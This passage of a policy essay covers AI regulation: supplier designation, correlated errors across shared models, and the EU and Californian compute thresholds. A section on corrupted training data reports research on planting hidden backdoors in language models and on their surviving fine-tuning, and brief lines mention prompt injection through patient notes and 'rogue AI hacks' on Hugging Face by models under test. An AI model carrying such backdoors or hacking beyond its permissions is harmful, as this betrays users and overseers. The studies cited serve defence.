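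A hospital version would also need to define failure more broadly. The financial regimes mainly aim to keep services running. If the sepsis alarm went offline, staff would probably notice and check patients in other ways. The alarm could do more harm if it kept running but missed cases, perhaps because a hospital had changed how it recorded laboratory results. Testing whether Epic could restore the alarm after an outage would not reveal this fault, so supervisors would also need evidence of the alarm's accuracy from several hospitals, as in the four-system study by Wong and colleagues.

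### A small firm can make a dangerous model

A developer might avoid the spending trigger by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already deals with similar tricks; banking regulators, for example, can treat companies under common control as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious, since so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier.

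Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that a small firm might honestly spend far less than $1 billion and still make a dangerous model. This could happen if dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, spread to models well behind the frontier. They reply that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks, so entity-based rules would remain necessary even if they were no longer enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining firms. They suggest a second set of entity-based rules if there are few such firms, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are many. They also mention strict limits on who may possess powerful models, but worry about the effect on personal liberty.

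Entity-based rules cannot be the only protection against dangerous models. Supervising critical suppliers would not help much, because a new firm with a dangerous model may have no important customers.

### Dependence is hard to measure before a failure

Financial regulators have better data than most regulators on how much firms depend on their suppliers, and Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the EU's method for choosing the first 19 critical suppliers as prescriptive. Yet on the day the authorities published the list, an outage at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and was not listed, disrupted services around the world.

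AI makes dependence on a supplier harder to measure. Hopkins and colleagues found that firms often know little about their suppliers' suppliers. A hospital, for example, may not know which model is inside a product it buys. An application maker can also switch models between yearly lists. The number of customers a model has also doesn't show how hard it is to replace. Changing to another company's interface may take a programmer an afternoon, but checking that the new model summarises cardiology notes safely could take months.

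Even without a perfect measure, regulators can designate the obvious cases first, as the EU and UK did with the large cloud companies, and add others as the registers improve. The British Treasury can also act without a recommendation, which lets it respond quickly when a failure reveals a dependence that nobody had recorded. This makes an imperfect list reasonable, but some suppliers will still escape supervision until something goes wrong.

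### Designation can look like an endorsement

A supplier might present its designation as a mark of quality. Hospitals and banks could then prefer designated suppliers and check them less carefully, which would increase the dependence that worried the regulator. The interest from AI companies that Andries described is consistent with this concern, though the companies may prefer dealing with one supervisor to answering separate questions from hundreds of banks. Under DORA, a supplier can apply for designation if the authorities have not already designated it.

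British rules forbid a designated supplier from implying that regulators have approved or endorsed it, but customers may still assume that they have. A health regulator could reduce this problem by publishing what it had and had not examined. If it had checked only whether Epic could keep the sepsis alarm running, hospitals would know that they still had to test the alarm's accuracy on their own patients.

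## Whether weaknesses in a shared model reach the applications built on it

The Future of Life Institute describes a foundation model as a "single failure point," which assumes that a flaw in the model will show up in the products built on it. The case for supervising Epic as a critical supplier depends on a similar assumption. Researchers have tested these assumptions mostly by checking whether systems that share a component fail on the same people or the same questions.

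Sharing can matter even when it makes no system less accurate. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject the same good applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all use one algorithm with the same criteria, the chance is 10%. For 1,000 good applicants who apply to all three employers, the mistakes fall like this:

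| Wrong rejections per applicant | Independent decisions | One shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |

Each column contains 300 wrong rejections, so an auditor who checked only the employers' error rates would see no difference. With the shared algorithm, more people get the correct decision from every employer, but the number of good applicants whom every employer rejects rises from one to 100.

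How much correlated failure matters depends on how many chances a person gets. A job seeker usually needs only one offer, so a first offer is worth far more than a second. A patient with sepsis is normally in one hospital, so it makes no difference to her whether another hospital's alarm would also have missed her. In medicine, correlated failure is more dangerous when a patient seeks a second opinion from a doctor who uses the same software, or when one bad update reaches many hospitals in the same week.

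Some people will be rejected everywhere in any market with more applicants than jobs, so being rejected everywhere isn't unfair in itself. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably object to it if a cheap, workable alternative existed. The alternative would have to shut out fewer people, not just different ones.

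### A better algorithm can leave employers worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves, using a simple model of hiring, that employers can also lose from sharing an algorithm. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with the same vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, including its mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

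If two firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm has overrated that candidate, there is no separate assessment to catch the mistake. An independent human evaluator might choose a better candidate, despite being less accurate overall.

The theorem has two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must still be better on average than its runner-up. The firm that hires second must also do better on average when its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because such a competitor is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm would choose whatever the other did, even though the firms would hire better people overall if both kept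 them.

The proof compares what a firm can expect from each choice. When a firm hires first, the average value of the person it hires is U_A if it uses the algorithm and U_H if it uses a human. U_AH is the average value of the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used a human, and U_AA and U_HH are defined in the same way. A firm is equally likely to go first or second, so if its competitor uses the algorithm, it compares U_A + U_AA with U_H + U_AH.

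If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, the firm prefers its own evaluator, because an independent opinion is worth having. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the two choices are equally good:

U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH

When both firms use this algorithm, the total value of their two hires is U_A + U_AA. When both use humans, it is U_H + U_HH, which is larger because the second firm does better when it hires after a less accurate competitor (U_HH > U_AH). If the vendor makes the algorithm very slightly more accurate, both firms will strictly prefer it, but the total value of their hires will still be lower than if both had used humans.

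The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, the hires are worth about 4% less. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators. If the algorithm is accurate enough, there is no loss. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found that under some assumptions about errors in the rankings, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or even helps.

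They left open how large the loss could be. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) answered this in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* for any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) If no candidate has negative value and each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, the hires are worth at least half the best achievable total. They call this "rather reassuring", but it still allows a large loss and does not limit how many applicants are rejected by every firm.

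The theorem applies to both narrow and general-purpose AI, but it depends on firms competing for the same people. Hospitals that use the sepsis alarm don't compete for patients in this way, so the theorem gives no reason to think that sharing the alarm makes their care worse.

### One vendor and 156 employers

The best field evidence on repeated rejection comes from a narrow system. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

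For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of other people in its database. But twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days. Forty-two of the models were also used by more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would automatically be rejected by it at another.

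Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers also ran applicants' gameplay through every model to see how they would have fared elsewhere. Every applicant would have passed at least one model. But applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring the rate of being rejected for every position below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

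Bommasani and colleagues compared this with the largest earlier study of hiring decisions, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The rate of universal rejection in that study was very close to what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. This makes it more likely that the shared vendor caused the pattern at pymetrics, although the two studies covered different jobs and different stages of hiring. The pymetrics data also can't show how many of the rejected applicants would have been good at the job.

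The study also found disparities that a regulator checking only the vendor's overall results would have missed. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. That is above the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rough warning level for discrimination. But when the researchers tested positions separately, about 11% fell below the warning level for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

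### Shared data and shared models

The pymetrics models had a vendor, a method and many inputs in common, so the field study can't show which of these caused the repeated rejections. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) used controlled experiments to try to separate the effects of shared data and shared models. It divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the example of three employers sharing one algorithm, this ratio would be 10% ÷ 0.1% = 100.

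To test the effect of sharing data, the researchers trained small models on loan and census records to predict different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In one version of the experiment, all the models learned from the same records, and in the other, each learned from a separate sample of the same kind of records. The models' average errors were almost identical, but models trained on the same records generally made errors about the same people more often.

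Sharing a general-purpose model had less predictable effects. The researchers adapted CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of images and captions, to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. The systems built on CLIP failed on the same people less often than systems trained from scratch, though the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that the systems trained from scratch all picked up quirks of the same collection of celebrity photos, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

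Failures also repeated more when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model. They found the same with RoBERTa, a language model. Epic's summariser adds a prompt to GPT-4 without changing the model, so it might inherit more of GPT-4's mistakes than a fine-tuned product would. But CLIP and RoBERTa are small and old by current standards, and the researchers did not test prompts.

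An application built on a shared model doesn't necessarily inherit all of the model's errors, and how many it inherits depends partly on what the application maker does to the model.

### Models from different makers also err together

Shared errors may not come mainly from using the same model, so hospitals and employers may not be able to protect themselves by buying from different companies. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three companies' commercial systems on each of three tasks: recognising facial emotions, understanding spoken commands and judging whether a text was positive. On all eleven datasets, all three companies' systems for the task failed on the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

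In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how more than 350 language models answered multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They then had 20 models score résumés and simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

| Outcome | Observed | Expected by chance |
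|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's, IBM's and Google's systems all misheard a spoken digit (Toups and colleagues) | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Two language models that were both wrong gave the same answer, in a set of 71 models (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 33% |
| The same, in a set of 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| An applicant got no interview from any of 20 employers using randomly chosen models (simulation by Kim and colleagues) | about 20% | 0.3% |

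Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes on the multiple-choice questions, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Newer studies also find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one model chose the right answer.

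*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models. When n estimates have errors with correlation r, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent estimates would:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Thirty estimates with a correlation of 0.59 are equivalent to about 1.65 independent estimates. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other models. This differs from what Kim and colleagues found, though the newer study covered only small models.

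Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared majority votes among varied groups of models with votes among equally capable groups chosen without regard to variety. The varied groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other groups.

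These results weaken the case for model diversity as a remedy, but they also complicate the case for regulating shared models. If two companies' models make the same mistake because they learned from similar text, fixing one model doesn't fix the other. A rule that applies to every major model maker might fix the mistake in both, if training caused it.

Two models that fail on the same question may not share a weakness, because the question may just be hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two large sets of test results, including data from the study of 350 models, and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less often than expected. Garg had worked on the earlier study of correlated errors and Raghavan on the monoculture theorem, both of which raised the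 concern about shared failures.

However, they could estimate a question's difficulty only from how many models got it wrong. If nearly all the models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it will look the same as ordinary hard questions. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

Toups and colleagues point out that a person whom every system fails is no better off if the cause is that their case is hard. But the cause matters a great deal to a regulator, because stricter rules for model makers could correct a shared gap in training data but would do little for a blurred X-ray that no system or doctor can read.

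Human decisions can be correlated too. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists succeeded and failed together even more than the models did. But the models failed together more often than chance would predict on the darkest skin and slightly less often than chance on the lightest, a racial pattern the dermatologists did not show.

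*Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites research on hiring in which American employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than White ones. The gap varied widely between employers, so an applicant who faced discrimination at one firm might avoid it at the next. The paper argues that correlated biases in language models would change this, leaving some groups more likely than others to be rejected everywhere.

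A shared model can also help the applicants it rates highly, while leaving others without a job. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer had one vacancy. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all the employers used the same model, because several employers wanted the same people, who could choose among the offers.

### Corrupted training data

The studies so far concern ordinary mistakes, while many of the proposed security rules are meant to stop faults that somebody plants on purpose. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much corrupted training data it takes to plant such a fault (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters,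 the adjustable numbers in a model. As few as 250 corrupted documents could plant a hidden fault at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to corrupt. For the largest model in this study, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. This supports the argument for requiring model makers to screen their data, though it shows how hard screening would be.

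The study does not show that such a fault would reach a hospital. The planted fault only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. In a smaller experiment with a different fault, more training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that planted faults can survive later training on clean data, and that they persist more strongly in larger models, up to the 4 billion parameters tested. Commercial models are often far larger, and their makers may use defences that neither study included.

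Traits that nobody planted can also persist. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the text used in a model's initial training affected how well the model behaved after later safety training, and that the benefits of better text lasted through further fine-tuning on harmless material. An application maker therefore can't count on fine-tuning to replace a model's existing tendencies, good or bad.

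Fine-tuning can also introduce problems. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) cites research showing that fine-tuning on harmless examples can undo some of a model's safety training. It also cites an experiment in which a hidden fault became active only after somebody else had fine-tuned the model. Testing the original model would not be enough to catch either problem, so the application maker would have to test the fine-tuned version as well.

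Buying from a different company is only a partial defence here too, because researchers have found that some attacks that work on one model also work on others.

### Faults and safeguards in the application

Many faults arise outside the shared model. A better version of GPT-4, for example, would not change the single prompt that Kahl and colleagues suspected of causing some of the notes summariser's omissions. The sepsis alarm can fail because of changes in a hospital's own records, even if Epic hasn't changed the model.

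Application makers can also stop some inherited faults. If the model inside a summariser sometimes leaves out drug allergies, the application maker could have ordinary software copy the allergy list from the patient's record and place it above every summary. The doctor would then see the allergies even when the model omitted them. Limiting which records the model can open likewise requires no change to the model. Both safeguards fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of the model alone.

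Such safeguards work best when the application maker knows what kind of failure to expect. Omitted allergies are an obvious danger, and limiting access to records helps against many attacks. A model that describes a severe condition as moderate is much harder to guard against, because the software would have to interpret the doctor's note rather than copy the right answer from one field in the record.

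An application maker might use a second language model to check the first. But if both models tend to make the same mistakes, the checker will approve some of them. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model usually gave models weaker than itself higher scores than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company as the marking model.

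Independent safeguards can stop a weakness in a shared model from doing harm, but every application maker has to build them. If 50 companies use the model and 45 add a good safeguard, the customers of the other five are still exposed. Repairing the model itself therefore has an advantage, provided the repair reaches all 50 companies.

### Whether a repair reaches every product

A repair reaches applications most easily when the model maker runs the model and gives customers access online. The maker can replace the faulty version, and every product that uses it changes at once. The repair spreads more slowly if the maker lets customers keep using an older version, as some do. An application maker with its own fine-tuned copy may have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model and test the result.

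A fix to a downloaded model reaches users only if they install it. If Alibaba published a corrected version of Qwen3-235B, the Brussels hospital's server would keep running the old one until somebody at the hospital replaced it.

Narrow products have the same problem. About three years after Epic released the second version of its sepsis alarm, more than 100 organisations were still using the first, even though Epic knew who they all were.

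A general improvement also may not help the people whom every system fails. Toups and colleagues followed the commercial systems from 2020 to 2022 and examined what changed when one became more accurate. On average, items that both competing systems also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes the system could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct. One update to Amazon's system for judging the tone of a text corrected 78 failures it had shared with both competitors but created 78 new shared failures.

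### Updates can break a validated product

The same thing can happen inside a single product. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", cases that a model got right before an update and gets wrong after it. Suppose a hospital tests a summariser on 1,000 sets of notes, and 900 of the summaries are acceptable. The model maker then releases an update that corrects 60 bad summaries and spoils 40 good ones. The number of acceptable summaries rises to 920, but the negative flip rate is 40 ÷ 900, or about 4.4%.

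Those 40 might be harmless changes in wording, or they might all be summaries for heart patients, and the hospital can't tell which from the new average. As the paper's title suggests, no universal warning sign would let it check only the summaries most likely to have gotten worse, so it would have to repeat much of its testing.

How much an update breaks depends partly on the application. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query, replacing older models with newer versions while keeping the prompts the same. For nearly every family of models, one prompt led to many more new errors than another. A model maker could therefore test an update thoroughly and still not know how it would affect a prompt it hadn't tested.

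Returning to the older model after a successful upgrade could cause more new errors than the upgrade did. An application maker that has adjusted its product to the new version might therefore have to test again before switching back.

Application makers may not know they need to test anything. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research showing that unannounced model updates often make existing prompts work less well. It adds that model makers publish release notes but rarely say which abilities have got worse. It recommends that application makers write tests for the risks specific to their product and review any update that fails them before using it.

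Online access to a shared model makes it easy to spread both repairs and new faults. If an update stops the model from obeying instructions hidden in patients' notes, every hospital should probably have it quickly, even if it makes a few summaries worse. But a hospital has good reason to keep the version it has tested when an update only makes the model's writing smoother. Regulators could require model makers to announce changes, describe known losses in performance and keep the old version available long enough for customers to test the new one, with an exception for serious security flaws. Application makers would still have to test the new version in their own products.

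## Whether generality and computing power are good guides to risk

A law that sets stricter rules for some AI needs a trigger that officials can check before anything has gone wrong. The EU AI Act relies mainly on a model's generality, which brings the model under Article 53, and the computing power used to train it, which usually decides whether Article 55 also applies. Neither property is dangerous in itself, so each is a useful trigger only if it tends to accompany dangers.

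### Breadth and complexity

Wolff and colleagues argue that the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 mixed up two properties, breadth and size. The draft defined a "general purpose AI system" by breadth alone, as one that people could adapt to many uses its maker had not planned. It defined a "foundation model" by both breadth and size, since such a model also had to be trained on "broad data at scale". The special duties applied only to foundation models. The draft's stated reason was that models with a narrower range of tasks are easier to interpret and therefore more predictable.

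Wolff and colleagues reply that a simple model can have many applications, while a very complicated one can do a single job and still be hard to explain. They accept that the draft had a point, because the newest models learn from unstructured data, such as unlabelled pictures, which makes it harder to work out how any part of the data affected the results. Still, they think breadth is the more likely reason for special rules, because the high-risk rules could already cover a complicated system with a known use but had trouble with systems that had no particular use.

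They also concluded that Parliament gave foundation models roughly the same duties as high-risk systems. This suggested to them that lawmakers were just marking some systems as important enough to regulate, without tailoring the rules to different risks. They thought regulators might come to rely on data protection law, where violations are easier to prove, and leave the AI Act largely symbolic.

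The final Act addresses some of these concerns. Articles 53 and 55 differ considerably from the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, and the AI Office has started to use its powers. The Act also separates breadth from size better than the draft did, because it uses size mainly to set a model's tier. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines brought size back into the definition of generality. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. They make exceptions for models above that threshold that do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

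### Three narrow systems

The first version of Epic's sepsis alarm was a narrow and fairly simple model, a logistic regression. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues checked its scores against the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

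| Result at the hospital's alert level | Stays |
|---|---|
| Sepsis, and the alarm flagged it | 843 |
| Sepsis, and the alarm missed it | 1,709 |
| All stays the alarm flagged | 6,971 |

The alarm missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Its area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, was 0.63. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. A later Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), found that the scores predicted sepsis about as well as guessing when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors began to suspect it.

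Epic has since replaced this version, though many customers were slow to switch. The Michigan study did not count patients whom the alarm harmed, and doctors recognised many of the cases it missed. The alarm's errors mattered for reasons unrelated to generality: sepsis can kill quickly, and hundreds of hospitals used the same product.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied another narrow algorithm in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. American health systems used it to choose patients for extra care, such as help from specially trained nurses. They compared the algorithm's risk scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White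 patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, but American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm's maker confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million people. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools, starting in May 2025.

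The problem was large largely because these algorithms scored so many people, about 200 million Americans a year by the industry's estimate. That figure includes people scored by other companies' products, many of which also predicted cost. The problem came both from many customers using the same supplier and from different suppliers using the same method, so counting only one algorithm's customers would have understated it.

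The harm in the third case, the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, is still only alleged. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday itself, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over nationwide. That July she extended the claim to people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

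Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, a figure that includes rejections in which AI played no part. If the allegations are true, the scale of the harm would come mostly from the number of employers that rely on Workday. The stakes of a single application are modest, but they add up for an applicant who faces the same software at every employer.

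These three cases show that an algorithm can cause widespread problems without being general or complicated. A law that covered only general-purpose systems would have missed all of them. The cases don't show that narrow systems are more dangerous on average than general-purpose ones, because mistakes in a risk score are easier to find than mistakes in free text. Researchers can compare the score with what later happened to the patient.

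### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The compute thresholds are based on the total number of operations used in training, not on how fast the computers run, although even Wolff and colleagues explain the EU's figure in operations per second.

Lawmakers had practical reasons to use training compute. Researchers had found that language models improved fairly predictably as developers used more compute, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms. The AI Act's recitals describe training compute only as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities.

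The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to report models above it to the government. The order was meant for the next generation of models, and no publicly known model had yet reached the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, so on biological risks the American government was stricter with a narrower kind of model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California had already borrowed the 10^26 figure for SB 1047 and later used it again in SB 53.

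European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was just below the amount used for the best-known model on the market. It covered the leading models of the day and very few others.

Neither figure could keep its meaning for long. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the time it takes to grow tenfold is:

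log(10) ÷ log(4.3) ≈ 1.6 years

California's higher threshold therefore amounts to a delay of only about 19 months. Our World in Data's highest estimate so far is 9.4 × 10^26 operations, or 94 times the EU's threshold, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Why training compute is a weaker guide now

Models increasingly improve their answers by working through a problem step by step before they reply. A threshold for training compute doesn't count the computing power this takes when somebody uses the model. Two hospitals could run the same model and get different results because one allows it more time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and it attributes this to such reasoning models.

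Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Data in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* show how much this stage can add. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text before the later stages, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure loss on different text, and the tests behind the index used different settings, so small gaps mean little.

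A lower loss doesn't guarantee a matching gain in ability either. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of capability have not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

Better methods also let newer models overtake older ones that used more computing power. Qwen3-235B, the model at the Brussels hospital, took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train by the earlier estimate, roughly a quarter of GPT-4's total, but it is better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. The EU's threshold would put GPT-4 in the upper tier and Qwen3-235B below it. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, to pass on abilities that took far more computing power to produce the first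 time.

Developers and regulators can also disagree about which operations to count. The Epoch AI database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes fine-tuning as well as the original training, and does not adjust for the precision of the numbers used. Many chips perform at least twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If two companies ran identical chips for the same three months, the one using 16-bit numbers could report 0.7 × 10^26 operations and the one using 8-bit numbers 1.4 × 10^26. Only the second would cross California's threshold, though its model might be no more capable.

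### What Anthropic's figures mean for the law

In December 2026, Anthropic published information about its training compute that most developers keep secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, so the figure isn't low simply because the company left out the later stages of training.

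California's SB 53 counts the computing power used for a model's original training together with that used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. One model above 10^26 operations makes its developer a "frontier developer". The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic earns far more than that. Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic may have a model above the computing threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it.

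So a single large model probably brings Anthropic under SB 53, but not every model Anthropic makes is covered. The published safety framework, the report that must accompany a new release and the duty to report critical incidents all concern frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trained one model above that threshold and five below it would have to publish a framework and protect whistleblowers, but it could release the five smaller models without the report, even if one of them was the most capable model in the world. A company with no model above the threshold would have no duties under the law.

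New York's legislature anticipated part of this problem. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, although the governor signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so we cannot infer from Kaplan's statement how many Claude models fall below it. The Act's recitals count the computation used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, but they do not mention the computation used to train the larger model that generated the data. A distilled model could therefore inherit abilities that took a lot of computation to develop and still have a low official total.

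Anthropic wants a lower American training-compute threshold. Co-founder Sam McCandlish says that capable models can fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change could affect it more than most developers.

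David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times below the computing power used to train the leading models. He also says it would impose costs on smaller developers, and that this could help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he was responding to a call by Anthropic's chief executive for federal legislation. His comparison fits models like GPT-6 Astra, but it fits Anthropic's models less well, because some that advanced the frontier were less than ten times above the threshold. His worry about small firms is reasonable, but lawmakers could address it with a revenue floor like California's.

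McCandlish's further claim, that the compute threshold is why the rules did not cover July's attack on Hugging Face, is doubtful. OpenAI was testing the models internally, and if they resembled GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, they were well above 10^26 anyway. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and hacking a company need not involve any of them.

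OpenAI itself has asked for changes to California's SB 53 that a lower compute threshold would not achieve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the EU's rules required OpenAI to report the attack but might not cover future incidents.

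### A cheap first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this criticism. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend them as a first filter for identifying models worth a closer look, but do not think compute alone should determine what a developer has to do about a model's risks. Used this way, a threshold can misclassify models fairly often and still save regulators a great deal of work.

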